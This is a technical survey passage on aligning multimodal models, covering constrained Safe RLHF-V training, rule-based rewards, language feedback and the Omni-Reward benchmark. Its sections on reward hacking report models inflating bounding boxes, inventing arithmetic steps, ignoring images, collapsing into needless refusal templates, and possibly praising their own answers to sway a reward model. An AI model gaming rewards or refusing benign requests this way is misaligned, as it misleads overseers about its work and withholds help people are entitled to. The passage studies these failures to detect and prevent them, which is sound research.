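In practice, a threshold may express a priority better than a strict order does. The developer asks for the most helpful response that is safe enough. *Safe RLHF* (2023) introduced this approach for text models, and *Safe RLHF-V* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extended it to models that give text answers about images.

Their dataset, BeaverTails-V, has two preference labels for each pair of responses, one for helpfulness and one for safety. It also grades harmful responses as minor, moderate or severe. The group cites evidence that GPT-4o labels as accurately as people do, which suggests that a model supplied many of the labels. From the helpfulness labels, the researchers train a reward model, R. From the safety labels, they train a cost model, C, with an extra term that pushes harmful responses above zero and safe ones below it. The objective is then

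maximise the average of R(x, y), subject to C(x, y) ≤ 0

To train towards this goal, they turn the constraint into a penalty with an adjustable weight, λ:

min over θ, max over λ ≥ 0, of −J_R(θ) + λ × J_C(θ)

where θ stands for the policy's parameters, J_R for its average reward and J_C for its average cost. Training alternates between improving the policy at the current λ and updating λ itself:

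λ ← λ + α × (J_C − b), kept between 0 and an upper limit

Here b is the permitted cost and α is the step size. When the policy's responses are too harmful on average, λ rises and training penalizes harm more heavily. When the average cost falls below the limit, λ falls and training gives relatively more weight to helpfulness. The developer thus chooses an acceptable level of harm, and training adjusts λ to reach it.

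The written objective applies to every response, but the algorithm controls only an average, so many safe answers could offset a few dangerous ones. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that the original text method offers no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to satisfy its constraint.

Ji, Chen and colleagues trained three open models and compared each model's answers before and after training. GPT-4o judged which answer was safer and which was more helpful. The table gives average win rates over five benchmarks, where 0.5 means no change.

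| Starting model | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.71 | 0.73 |

Both win rates were above 0.5 for every model on every benchmark. The paper's headline gains are 34.2% in safety and 34.3% in helpfulness, apparently relative to the starting value of 0.5.

Training on only one kind of label produced less balanced results. On the BeaverTails-V test with LLaVA-1.5, DPO on the helpfulness labels reduced the safety win rate to 0.235, while PPO on the safety labels raised it to 0.957, compared with 0.579 for Safe RLHF-V. Safe RLHF-V therefore didn't produce the safest model, but its constraint was intended to balance helpfulness and safety.

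None of these baselines was trained on a single overall verdict for the same pairs, a comparison that would have measured more directly what a single label loses. A more informative test compared an adjustable λ with a fixed one on Qwen2-VL. With a fixed λ, equivalent to an ordinary weighted sum, the results depended heavily on the value chosen, and extreme values led to gibberish. With the adjustable λ, both win rates ended near 70% for a range of starting values. This is good evidence that a threshold is easier to set than a weight, at least for this model and these two criteria.

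The judging instructions may have made helpfulness and harmlessness look more compatible than they are. They required GPT-4o to give a plain refusal zero on both, while a refusal with advice and explanation could score higher on both. A model could therefore raise both scores by writing longer and more cautious answers. In response to one question about getting round computer security, the trained model recommended strong passwords. GPT-4o called this answer more helpful, although it also wrote that the answer didn't address the question.

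Developers can add more constraints in the same way. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) analyses a version for text in which some objectives have minimum thresholds and the policy maximises the others. A video developer could set minimums for sound quality and temporal consistency and maximise prompt adherence. Each constraint would need its own labels, and some criteria need more labels than others. With 5,000 pairs, the reward model in Safe RLHF-V predicted 82.2% of helpfulness preferences, while the cost model predicted 54.5% of safety preferences. With 30,000 pairs, the figures were 86.3% and 80.4%.

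### When single labels are enough

Separate labels may be unnecessary if people make stable trade-offs and the pairs are varied enough. Suppose users value a clip at w × picture + (1 − w) × sound. If they prefer a clip that is one point better in picture and one point worse in sound than another, w must be above 1/2. If they reject a clip that is one point better in picture and two points worse in sound, w must be below 2/3. These two choices place w between 1/2 and 2/3 without users giving reasons, and further pairs would narrow the range.

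*Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) shows when this succeeds. If people's choices contain no errors, the number of comparisons a learner needs to predict new choices grows only in proportion to the number of criteria. With realistic errors, this guarantee fails for arbitrary data, because the paired responses may be so close that the choices are almost random. It holds again under extra assumptions about how the responses and errors are distributed.

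Recovering the weights is harder. In a dataset where clips with better pictures always have better sound, any positive weights predict every choice correctly. The reward model would look accurate, but it might badly misjudge a policy that learns to sacrifice sound for picture. Ge and colleagues proved that a learner cannot recover the weights from arbitrary data, even when the choices contain no errors, but can do so efficiently if it chooses which pairs people compare. They also cite an earlier result that pairs the learner did not choose are sufficient if errors follow the Bradley-Terry model and the pairs vary enough in every criterion. In *Preference Identification*, Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2018) found something similar for economic choices. Under suitable conditions, enough binary choices identify a person's preferences, but identifying a utility function is harder.

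Evidence from text also favours simple labels. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026) analyses HelpSteer3, a dataset with preferences, scores and written comments. Binary preferences contained most of the information needed to recover the annotators' combined preference, and the scores and comments added only a little. This test suits binary labels because the target is an overall preference. The survey recommends richer feedback for finding where a chain of reasoning goes wrong or for expressing a particular requirement.

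### What more modalities change

Hidden criteria, cycles and strict priorities are also problems for text, and most of the experiments on them used text. Additional modalities mainly make it harder to meet the conditions under which single labels are enough. The align-anything-200k dataset uses four criteria for text conversation and seven for video. Four criteria can conflict in 6 pairs and seven in 21, so a video dataset has to cover many more trade-offs, and a dataset of video with sound would have to cover even more.

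Ge and colleagues also assume that the learner can already measure each criterion. A reward model for video has to learn from the labels both what a crackling soundtrack sounds like and how much it matters. If crackling is rare in the training data, or usually occurs in clips that lose the comparison for other reasons, the model may not learn either.

Annotators may also differ more in what they notice, which could be one reason for the lower agreement on images, audio and video. Ji, Chen and colleagues report that people gave inconsistent safety labels because they focused on different parts of an image, so the group introduced grades of severity. The group also found the constrained training less stable than for text alone. Simple updates to λ could make the model collapse, so the researchers had to impose the upper limit.

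## Rule-based rewards and how models exploit them

Rule-based rewards need no preference labels, so they avoid the problem of hidden criteria. They helped produce strong reasoning in text models, and developers now apply them to images, audio and video. But a rule covers only what somebody thought to check, usually the final answer and its format. A model can often get both right without using the image or recording.

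### Why developers turned to rules

The success of DeepSeek-R1 made rule-based rewards popular. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an earlier version, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained with only two rewards of equal weight. One was for a correct final answer, checked against a known result in mathematics or by running test cases on code. The other was for putting the reasoning between designated tags. During training, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

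The developers avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because they had seen policies exploit them in large-scale training and because retraining them takes extra compute. They used learned rewards for general requests, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final reinforcement learning stage. They found that longer training on those rewards could lead to reward hacking.

Even for text, the rules missed some problems. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, but neither reward penalised this. For DeepSeek-R1, the developers added a third rule that rewarded a higher share of words in the target language. This made the reasoning more readable but slightly lowered performance. They also acknowledge that reliable rewards are hard to build for tasks such as writing. The same difficulty applies to generating images, sound and video.

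### Checkable answers beyond text

Multiple-choice questions are the simplest case. The program compares one letter with the answer key, whether the question is about a photograph, a song or a film. Training on such questions has raised the scores of several models. However, a random guess among four options is right a quarter of the time, and GRPO then reinforces whatever reasoning came before the lucky guess.

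Rules can also check locations. According to *PointRL* (2026), rewards for visual tasks usually measure answer accuracy and the overlap between predicted and correct boxes or outlines. The paper adds a reward for pointing at objects, which matches the model's points to the correct targets and checks for duplicates and the right number of points. Without the checks on number and duplicates, a model could place several points on the easiest object.

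Structured parsing converts an input into a record with fixed fields. Rules can then score long outputs, because a program can compare each field with a reference. *Youtu-Parsing-Omni* (2026) describes an open model with 5 billion parameters that parses documents, images, audio and video. The model is full-modal only in input, since it outputs only text. For a segment of video, the record includes the start and end times, visible objects, spoken words and sound events.

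The reward is zero if the program cannot decode the record or finds no main content in it. Otherwise it is

R = format × (1 − 0.6 × repetition) × (1 − 0.7 × omission) × accuracy

limited to the range from 0 to 1. The accuracy score depends on the task. For objects in a photograph, similarity of the text counts for 0.7 and overlap of the boxes for 0.3. If the reference contains descriptions, half of the accuracy score measures how closely the model's wording matches them. A correctly formatted record with an accuracy of 0.8, a repetition score of 0.5 and no omissions would receive 1 × 0.7 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.56. The two penalties close off obvious exploits, such as repeating a correct line or transcribing only the easy parts of a page.

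After supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning with this reward raised the model's score on OmniDocBench, a benchmark of document pages, by only 0.24 points. A later distillation stage, in which a copy of the model that could see the reference record supplied a target for every token, added 1.75 points. The developers say that a single reward is hard to define across such varied criteria and gives feedback only on the record as a whole. Both stages used the same number of training tokens, but distillation built on the earlier stage, so the order may account for part of the difference. These figures cover only documents.

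### What the rules leave unchecked

A correct answer doesn't show how the model reached it. If the text of a geometry question gives most of the measurements, a correct answer earns the same reward whether the model read the diagram or guessed what it contained. *ASTERISM* (2026) points out that because GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, the update also treats an answer read off one image the same as one that combines several.

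Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, measured how much the gains from training depend on the images. They trained Qwen2.5-VL, an open model for images and text, on geometry problems with rewards for correctness and format. They repeated the training with a blank gray canvas in place of every image, and tested both versions with the real images. With gray canvases, the 3-billion-parameter model improved 52% as much as it did with real images, and the 7-billion-parameter model improved 78% as much. Learning the answer format doesn't explain the smaller model's result, because the percentage was about the same on questions where the model already gave a readable answer before this training.

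Training with real images can also damage visual skills without any sign in the reward. In two longer runs of the smaller model, accuracy on the geometry problems rose from 17.5% to about 44–45%, while accuracy on a separate test of finding named points in coordinate plots fell from 45.5% to about 41%.

Models can also exploit rewards for locating objects. Programs commonly measure overlap as the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If an object fills 60% of a photograph, a box around the whole photograph scores 0.6, enough to pass a threshold of 0.5. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes models that expand boxes to the full image or shrink them to a single pixel to raise their hit rates. Developers have responded by penalizing box size and redundant predictions, and by raising the overlap threshold during training.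 The paper also describes models that invent arithmetic steps that happen to produce the right number.

Audio tasks probably have the same weakness. If a transcript is enough to answer a question about a recording, a correct answer is no evidence that the model registered the speaker's tone. Ye and colleagues suggest basing these tasks on distinctions that a transcript omits, but their experiments use only images.

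### A controlled study of reward hacking

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on these exploits. The researchers trained models with rewards of varying quality and used a separate judge to check whether the responses improved. In the main task, which is about safety, the model receives an image and a question, and it should answer harmless questions and refuse dangerous ones. The "clean" test set has 239 benign and 81 risky items. A second set of 512 items includes 182 ambiguous ones, whose level of risk is unclear even to people. The researchers also ran some experiments on questions about charts.

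The experiments used four sizes of Qwen3-VL, an open model for images and text, ranging from 2 billion (2B) to 32 billion (32B) parameters. Each model went through supervised fine-tuning and then GRPO. The simplest reward for the safety task, called outcome-only, depends mainly on the item's risk label and whether the response contains a refusal phrase such as "I cannot".

| Item | Reward for refusing | Reward for answering |
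|---|---|---|
| Risky | 3 | −3 |
| Benign | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| Ambiguous | 2 | 0.5 |

Yao and colleagues deliberately skewed this reward towards refusal. Suppose a model cannot tell whether an item is benign or risky and puts the chance of risk at p. Refusing has the higher expected reward when

3p − 1.5(1 − p) > −3p + 1.5(1 − p)

which simplifies to p > 1/3. The reward also takes no account of what an answer says. It subtracts 0.01 points per word, as the other safety rewards do, so a short and empty reply to a benign question can score higher than a full one.

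The answer-aware reward gives less weight to the decision to refuse and no longer favours refusing ambiguous items. It adds up to 3 points for using words from a reference answer, calculated as 3 × √(share of the reference's words that appear in the response). A response that contains a quarter of those words earns 1.5 points. The evidence-aware reward also checks whether the response reflects the image.

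To judge the results, Yao and colleagues used a larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, which they call the oracle. It received the image, the question, the risk label and the reference answer along with the responses. They report three main measures:

- The reward hacking rate is the share of the trained model's responses that the judge labels as hacking, such as needless refusals and generic replies.
- The newly rewarded failure rate is the same share, but only among items where the trained model's response earns a higher training reward than the response of the fine-tuned model it started from.
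- The reward-oracle gap is the average change in the judge's quality score, on a scale from 0 to 10, between the starting model and the trained one.

Suppose the judge labels 40 of 100 responses as hacking, and the reward rose on 60 items, 30 of which have hacked responses. The hacking rate is 40%, and the newly rewarded failure rate is 50%. The second figure is higher because the reward rose disproportionately on hacked responses. Yao and colleagues take this as proof that training creates new failures, but the measure alone doesn't establish that, because the starting model may have failed on the same items. A fall in the quality score is more direct evidence of damage.

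### Effects of model size and reward design

The table gives the hacking rate on the safety task, in per cent.

| Reward and test set | 2B | 4B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-only, clean | 42.6 | 33.2 | 19.1 | 18.3 |
| Answer-aware, clean | 25.5 | 16.6 | 14.5 | 11.9 |
| Answer-aware, with ambiguous items | 30.6 | 19.9 | 19.5 | 15.8 |
| Evidence-aware with keywords, clean | 27.7 | 20.0 | 17.2 | 14.1 |

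Larger models hacked less, and the answer-aware reward reduced hacking at every size, but neither eliminated it. With the outcome-only reward, the 2B model's reward kept rising while the quality of its responses fell by an average of 0.98 points. Under both rewards, the newly rewarded failure rate was higher than the hacking rate for the 2B and 32B models.

The hacking rate also understates the damage. Under the outcome-only reward, the 32B model hacked 18.3% of its responses, but 54.9% scored lower than the starting model's, so at least 36.6% were worse without counting as hacking. Under the answer-aware reward, average quality improved at every model size, by 0.01 to 0.48 points, but 26.4% of the 32B model's responses and 41.7% of the 8B model's still scored lower than before.

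Hacking became more common when ambiguous items were added to the training and test data. Under the outcome-only reward, the 2B model's rate rose from 42.6% to 48.1%. Those figures average over all items. If the rate on benign and risky items had stayed at 42.6%, the rate on ambiguous ones would have been about 58%. Because the training data changed too, some of the increase may come from what the models learned rather than from the difficulty of the questions.

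Yao and colleagues tried rewarding format alone on chart tasks. The reward rose to 4.7 times its starting value, while accuracy rose to only 1.1 times its own. Per unit of reward gained, accuracy improved less than a quarter as much as it did with answer-aware rewards.

The high hacking rate under the outcome-only reward is unsurprising, because that reward encourages refusals and the judge counts needless refusals as hacking. The comparisons between rewards and between model sizes are more informative, but they still depend on a judge from the same model family as the models in training, and the researchers did not check its verdicts against large-scale human annotation. The quality scores were also not blind, because the judge's instructions identified which response came from the starting model and which from the trained one.

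### Keyword checks and a model as judge

The evidence-aware reward was meant to make the safety models use the image. Another model prepared a list of visible objects, people and actions for each image, with 19 entries on average. A response earned credit for mentioning entries on the list and lost points for content words that were in neither the list nor the reference answer.

This made hacking slightly more common than under the answer-aware reward. A model can name objects without using them to answer the question. The judge's instructions for the chart task include an example of this fault: "I cannot assist. The image contains knives." The penalty can also apply to a sound explanation that uses no words from either list. The increases were small, between 2.2 and 3.4 percentage points, or about 7 to 11 responses out of 320. Hacking rose at all four sizes, which makes chance a less likely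 explanation, but the four comparisons used the same test items.

On charts, Yao and colleagues replaced the keywords with a vision-language model, which takes in images and text. The model checked whether the claims in each response were grounded in the image. A grounded response scored 2 points, a partly grounded one 0.5 and an ungrounded one −2, and this score had half weight in the total reward. The hacking rate fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. They conclude that evidence rewards help when the verifier is reliable and do harm when it is not.

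The conclusion is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. It used keyword checks for the safety task and a model judge for the chart task, so the task changed along with the verifier. Qwen3-VL-235B was both the chart judge and the model that later measured hacking, so the policy may simply have learned to score well with that model. A fairer test would apply both kinds of check to the same task and use people or an unrelated model to measure hacking.

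Until someone runs that test, it seems sensible to follow the researchers' advice and leave visual evidence out of the reward if a developer can verify it only by keywords. Another option is to stop the update on an example when the model fails a check of its perception. Wang and colleagues describe a method called PEARL that does this so that a correct final answer cannot compensate for misreading the image.

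### GRPO, RLOO and DAPO under an extreme reward

Yao and colleagues also compared three algorithms under a reward designed to be exploited. A response earned 5 points if it matched one exact refusal sentence and 1 point if it merely included "sorry" or "cannot". Any other response earned −1, and long responses lost more. The reward did not depend on whether the question was dangerous, so a policy could maximise it by answering every question with the same refusal sentence.

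The algorithms were GRPO and two alternatives, RLOO and DAPO. RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) compares each reward with the average of the other rewards in the group and does not divide by the standard deviation. DAPO is a variant of GRPO that sets separate limits on how far an update can raise or lower a token's probability.

Suppose one of eight responses contains the exact sentence and earns 5, while the others earn −1. GRPO gives that response an advantage of 2.65, the same as if the rewards were 1 and 0, while RLOO gives it 6. Yao and colleagues argue that GRPO's normalisation dilutes extreme rewards in this way, while RLOO preserves more of their size and so speeds up the collapse into one template.

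The table shows the hacking rates that they report for models of 2B to 8B.

| Algorithm | Hacking rate |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 48–53% across sizes |
| RLOO | 67–68% across sizes |
| DAPO | 67.2% at 2B, 48.5% at 4B, 45.5% at 8B |

They call GRPO the most consistently resistant and recommend it when the reward may be unreliable. But DAPO had the lowest rate at 8B, so GRPO's advantage over DAPO is clear only for the smallest model. All three algorithms did serious damage. At 8B, the judge scored responses to benign questions lower than the starting model's in 86.1% of cases for RLOO and 73.9% for DAPO.

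GRPO may have resisted the bad reward partly because it learned more slowly. At 2B, RLOO reached a high reward fastest and GRPO slowest. Training lasted only two passes through 500 examples, so GRPO might end up with the same template if trained longer. Slower learning would also be a drawback if the reward were good. The comparison therefore gives reason to distrust RLOO with an exploitable reward, but little reason to expect GRPO to make such a reward safe.

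### Signs to monitor in training

A reward can rise because the model is learning or because it is hacking the reward, so developers need measurements that don't come from the reward itself. *A Survey of Generative Categories and Techniques in Multimodal Generative Models* (Han, Mubarak and colleagues, 2026) also concludes that, for models that generate images, music and video, an improvement in the training score needs confirmation from outside the scoring process. A developer can set aside a sample of prompts and have people, or a model not used in training, judge the responses at regular intervals.

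Yao and colleagues recommend tracking the newly rewarded failure rate on such a sample. If it exceeds the overall hacking rate, bad responses are over-represented among those whose reward rose. It also helps to track the share of responses that became worse, since the average can improve even when many do. Some warning signs can be detected without a judge. Yao and colleagues counted all refusals and, separately, those of at most 20 tokens, which reveal a collapse into templates. When the task is to locate objects, a sudden change in the typical size of predicted boxes would be a similar warning.

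Other tests show whether the model depends on the image. Ye and colleagues remove images at test time to see whether correct answers need them, and compare normal training with training on gray canvases to see whether the improvement came from the training images. A model can pass the first test and fail the second. In their geometry experiment, accuracy improved very little over the untrained model when they removed the test images, even though much of the gain had come from training without images.

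Developers also need to measure the skill they want to teach, because the reward may level off early while the skill is still improving. Ye and colleagues trained a model to find points in coordinate plots from descriptions such as "the lowest point". The reward passed 0.97 out of 1 by step 13, but accuracy on plots with more points kept improving until step 75, so stopping when the reward levelled off would have missed much of the improvement.

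## Written feedback and stated criteria as training signals

A written critique can identify a fault that no rule covers, and it gives the reason for a judgment, which a preference label omits. Some developers train a model to criticise answers, then train on the revised answers. Others give the reward model a written criterion with every pair of responses, or train it to write out its reasoning before it scores them. The gains are clearest for text answers, and the evidence for generated images, video and sound is much weaker.

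### Learning from language feedback

Ji and colleagues introduced learning from language feedback in December 2024, using the critiques and suggestions in align-anything-200k. The method works as follows:

1. The developers fine-tune a copy of the starting model to write feedback c on a response y to a prompt x, by minimising −log P(c | x, y).
2. The starting model answers a new prompt, the feedback model comments on the answer, and the starting model answers again with the suggested improvement added to the prompt.
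3. The two answers form a preference pair, with the second as the preferred response. The developers use many such pairs for DPO, or to train a reward model for PPO.

Suppose a model's first beach clip has a red ball and a crackling soundtrack, and the feedback is that the waves should sound clean. If the second clip differs mainly in its sound, the pair provides more information about sound than two clips from different models that differ in every respect. But each pair still has a single label, so the second clip would count as better overall even if the ball had turned blue. This can easily happen with pictures, because the model generates a new picture from the longer prompt instead of editing its first attempt, and may lose something good in the original.

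Ji and colleagues used GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro to judge whether the second answer was better. They also tried using the starting model as its own critic, without training it to give feedback. The table shows the percentage of comparisons that the second answer won.

| Task | Untrained critic | Trained feedback model |
|---|---|---|
| Text and image to text | 44.8 | 57.8 |
| Text and audio to text | 47.5 | 64.5 |
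| Text and video to text | 39.6 | 63.8 |
| Text to image | 33.4 | 56.9 |
| Text and image to text and image | 41.8 | 67.2 |

Without training, the models' own advice usually made their answers worse, so the annotated feedback matters. Even with a trained feedback model, the second answer failed to win 33–43% of the time. The method still labels it as preferred, so a large minority of the pairs may be mislabeled.

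### The "5.83 times" improvement

Ji and colleagues trained five open models on ordinary binary preferences and on an equal number of pairs from language feedback. The table gives each model's starting score and the change after training.

| Benchmark and model | Start | DPO, binary | DPO, feedback | PPO, binary | PPO, feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Bench, LLaVA-1.5-7B | 90.03 | −1.83 | +7.33 | +2.64 | +8.73 |
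| LLaVA-Bench, LLaVA-1.5-13B | 90.46 | +7.90 | +9.87 | +5.17 | +10.13 |
| MIA-Bench, LLaVA-1.5-7B | 61.15 | +3.15 | +4.17 | +9.79 | +11.44 |
| MIA-Bench, LLaVA-1.5-13B | 70.34 | +0.38 | +5.09 | +6.23 | +9.92 |
| ImageReward, Chameleon-7B | −0.80 | +0.15 | +0.34 | +0.28 | +0.36 |
| HPS v2, Chameleon-7B | 25.19 | +0.37 | +0.43 | +0.37 | +0.52 |
| InterleavedBench, Chameleon-7B | 1.63 | +0.02 | +0.07 | −0.28 | +0.15 |
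| Video-ChatGPT, Qwen2-VL-7B | 3.01 | +0.02 | +0.28 | +0.01 | +0.04 |
| AIR-Bench, Qwen2-Audio-7B | 6.61 | +0.03 | +0.10 | −0.12 | +0.02 |

Language feedback did better in all 18 comparisons, which is hard to attribute to chance. The headline claim, an average improvement 5.83 times that of ordinary RLHF, is much less informative because ratios between small gains are unstable. On Video-ChatGPT, which scores answers about videos from 1 to 5, DPO gained 0.02 points with binary preferences and 0.28 with feedback, a ratio of 14. Had the first gain been 0.03, the ratio would have been about 9. With PPO on the same benchmark, the gains were 0.01 and 0.04, which are both negligible but give a ratio of 4.

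In three comparisons, binary preferences lowered the score, so a ratio is meaningless. The other 15 ratios average 3.7, with a median of 2.0, and two of them make up half of their sum. Ji and colleagues do not explain how they calculated 5.83.

The differences in points are a better guide. On questions about images, language feedback raised scores by 1 to 9 points over binary preferences. That is a useful gain, although LLaVA-Bench has only 90 questions. The differences are small on audio questions and generated images, and the experiments did not train any model to produce video or sound.

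The comparison also changes the source of the answers, as well as the kind of feedback. The new pairs contain the model's own answers, whereas the binary pairs in align-anything-200k come from 27 different models. A model may benefit from training on its own mistakes even without written feedback. In a fairer baseline, annotators would only choose the better of two answers sampled from the model being trained.

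Ji and colleagues also trained feedback models on 25%, 50% and 75% as many feedback items as there were binary labels, and generated the same number of pairs from each. DPO on these pairs still beat DPO on the binary labels. They conclude that a smaller amount of written feedback is more effective than many binary labels. But they compare numbers of items, and writing a critique takes longer than making a choice. If it takes more than four times as long, even the 25% condition uses more of the annotators' time than the full set of binary labels.

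### Stating the criterion with each pair

In learning from language feedback, the text helps to create the pairs and then drops out. *Omni-Reward* keeps it as an input to the reward model. Each record has the form (x, y₁, y₂, c, p), where x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the responses, c is a criterion in ordinary language and p is the response that is better by that criterion. The reward model minimises the usual Bradley-Terry loss, except that the score also depends on c:

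loss = −log sigmoid(r(c, x, chosen) − r(c, x, rejected))

In the beach example, clip A has the red ball and clip B has the clean sound. The label is A under the criterion "the ball should be red" and B under "the waves should sound clean". Without the criterion as input, an ordinary reward model gets two contradictory records, and it minimizes its average loss by scoring the clips equally, for a loss of 0.693 on each record. A reward model that takes the criterion as input can score A two points higher on the first record and B two points higher on the second, which reduces the loss to 0.127 on each.

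In one such pair from the benchmark, both recordings contain a woman's speech followed by a dog barking and whimpering. The speech is clearer in the second recording, but the sounds are easier to tell apart in the first.

Separate criteria keep the labels consistent, but adding up the scores introduces weights that nobody chose. Suppose labellers agree on the ball's colour 95% of the time and on the better soundtrack 70% of the time. The Bradley-Terry score gaps are then log(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 and log(0.70/0.30) = 0.85. Colour counts about three and a half times as much as sound in the total, only because labellers agree about it more often.

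### The Omni-Reward benchmark, data and models

The *Omni-Reward* benchmark has 3,725 labelled pairs of responses in nine tasks. Four tasks have text responses, either to text alone or to questions about images, video or audio. Another four generate images, video, audio or 3D objects, and the last is image editing. Annotators judged each pair by criteria specific to its prompt and could label the two responses as equally good.

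The training data are separate and much larger. They consist of about 248,000 general preference pairs from existing datasets and 69,000 pairs with a stated criterion. Less than 4% of all pairs involve video, and none involve audio or 3D objects. About three quarters of the pairs with criteria have text responses, and the rest have image responses.

The researchers trained two reward models. The scoring version, built on the open model MiniCPM-o-2.6, gives each response a number. They froze its image and audio encoders and trained only the language model and a small output layer for the score. The reasoning version, built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, takes both responses, writes an explanation and names the better one. They trained it with GRPO, rewarding it when its choice matched the label. They used only 10,000 pairs for this version, about 3% of the data, and it does not handle audio.

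The scoring version chose the right response 73.68% of the time when the researchers left out ties, and 65.36% when it also had to recognise them. The reasoning version reached 69.71% and 60.18%. The 65.36% figure is somewhat generous, because the scoring version treats two responses as tied when their scores are close enough, and the researchers used the cut-off that gave the highest accuracy on the benchmark itself.

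The table shows accuracy with ties (%) for the scoring version, trained with and without the pairs that state a criterion, and for the other models tested.

| Task | Other models, average | Scoring version, all data | Scoring version, no criteria in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 67.3 | 75.3 | 54.9 |
| Questions about images | 55.5 | 60.2 | 49.8 |
| Questions about video | 63.0 | 68.9 | 64.8 |
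| Questions about audio | 59.7 | 70.6 | 55.7 |
| Image generation | 55.3 | 58.4 | 59.1 |
| Video generation | 55.6 | 64.1 | 61.1 |
| Audio generation | 34.8 | 64.0 | 64.0 |
| 3D generation | 54.0 | 67.9 | 64.9 |
| Image editing | 48.6 | 59.0 | 53.7 |

*Omni-Reward* reports that existing models do worst on audio generation, 3D generation and image editing. This is clearest for audio generation, where the six other models that could process audio averaged only 52.6% even without ties, close to guessing. 3D generation stands out less, since its average is within two points of the averages for image and video generation.

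The scoring version's overall result is close to the best of the general-purpose models, which date from 2024 and 2025. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 66.54% with ties, but on only seven tasks, because it could not process audio. The scoring version averaged 64.8% on the same seven.

### What training on criteria adds

Without the criterion data, the scoring version's overall accuracy with ties fell from 65.36% to 58.67%. Nearly all the large drops were on tasks with text responses, including 20 points on text alone and 15 on questions about audio. Accuracy did not change on generated audio and rose slightly on generated images. On text, the version without criterion data did worse than MiniCPM-o-2.6 before any reward training (61.4%), which suggests that training on general preferences had taught it to favor certain responses regardless of the stated criterion.

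The mix of data may explain part of this pattern, since no criteria concerned video or audio. But 17,000 criteria concerned images, with no visible benefit there. Criteria for images may also conflict less often than criteria for text, so that the generally better image tends to win under any of them. This explanation is supported by the score of HPSv2, which learned from general choices between images and reached 63.9% on image generation, compared with 58.4% for *Omni-Reward*'s scoring version.

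A version trained only on generated images and video did worse on text than the untrained model, and a version trained only on text answers about images did worse on generated images. Training on the full mixture avoided both declines.

Large models, too, follow a stated criterion only partly. The researchers first asked models which response they preferred without giving a criterion, then asked again with one. When the correct answer under the criterion differed from the model's first preference, accuracy was 26.3 points lower for GPT-4o-mini and 18.5 points lower for Claude 3.5 Sonnet than when the two matched. A model that ignored the criterion would score 100% when they matched and 0% when they differed, so both models clearly used it. Some of the gap may also come from misperception, because a model that misreads a picture without a criterion will probably misread it again with one.

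An example in the *Omni-Reward* preprint shows how a judge can depart from the stated criterion. The task was to replace a cup of coffee in a picture with beer, and the criterion was whether beer clearly appeared where the coffee had been. The human label favoured the second image. GPT-4o found recognisable beer in both images but chose the first because the second contained extra glasses and changes elsewhere in the scene. Those are reasonable objections to the edit as a whole, but most have little to do with the criterion.

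*Omni-Reward* measures only how well reward models predict labels on fixed pairs. It does not use those models to train a policy, so it remains unknown whether a generator would improve under such a reward or learn to exploit it.

### Reward models that reason before scoring

A reward model that explains its judgement is easier to inspect, but the explanation does not always improve the judgement. In the *Omni-Reward* tests, writing a critique before judging raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-3B from 40.9% to 49.6%. Accuracy fell slightly for Gemma-3-27B, from 66.6% to 65.0%, and hardly changed for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Reinforcement learning that rewards the final choice does not check the explanation, and when there are only two options, a guess is rewarded half the time.

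Reasoning models also tend to be better at comparing responses than at scoring them one at a time. Six general-purpose models were 18 to 29 points less accurate when they scored each response separately than when they saw both responses together. This is a problem for reinforcement learning, which needs a score for every response.

*Generative RLHF-V* (Zhou, Ji et al., 2025), by a team that overlaps with the one behind align-anything-200k, addresses this problem in two stages. In the first, reinforcement learning trains a reward model to infer what people wanted and then score a pair of responses in agreement with the human choice. In the second, the policy generates a group of responses to each prompt, and the reward model scores them by comparing them with one another.

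A simple way to turn such comparisons into one reward per response is to average its scores. With four responses, each takes part in three comparisons, so a response that scores 8, 7 and 6 out of 10 gets a reward of 7. Averaging reduces the effect of random errors in individual comparisons and of a single unusually weak or strong opponent. The reward is still relative to the group, so the best of four bad answers gets a high reward. Like the Borda count, averaging can also favour a response that fails badly on a criterion held by a minority.

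Zhou and colleagues report that the full method improved four multimodal language models by 18.1% across seven benchmarks, compared with 5.3% for ordinary RLHF. This large difference combines the effects of a reasoning reward model and group comparison. The gain also grew almost linearly with the number of candidate responses. This trend probably has a limit, because going from four candidates to eight raises the number of pairs from 6 to 28 but reduces the random error in each average by only about a third, if the errors are independent.

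A reward model that reads and reasons about text may also be swayed by persuasive wording in the answers it scores. A policy could learn to describe its own answers as careful and complete, and the reward model might repeat that description in its reasoning and raise the score. Developers can test for this by adding such praise to weak answers and checking whether their scores rise.

### Who supplies the words

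Someone has to write every critique or criterion, and good criteria are hard to write. Three doctoral students from the *Omni-Reward* team wrote the criteria and labelled the pairs for the benchmark. They discarded 23% of the items because the criterion was too vague or too specific, and another 15% because they could not agree on the label. At that rate, 3,725 usable items require about 6,000 attempts. The annotators agreed fairly well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.70 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Stating the criterion probably raised agreement, but the annotators were also a small group who had designed the task together.

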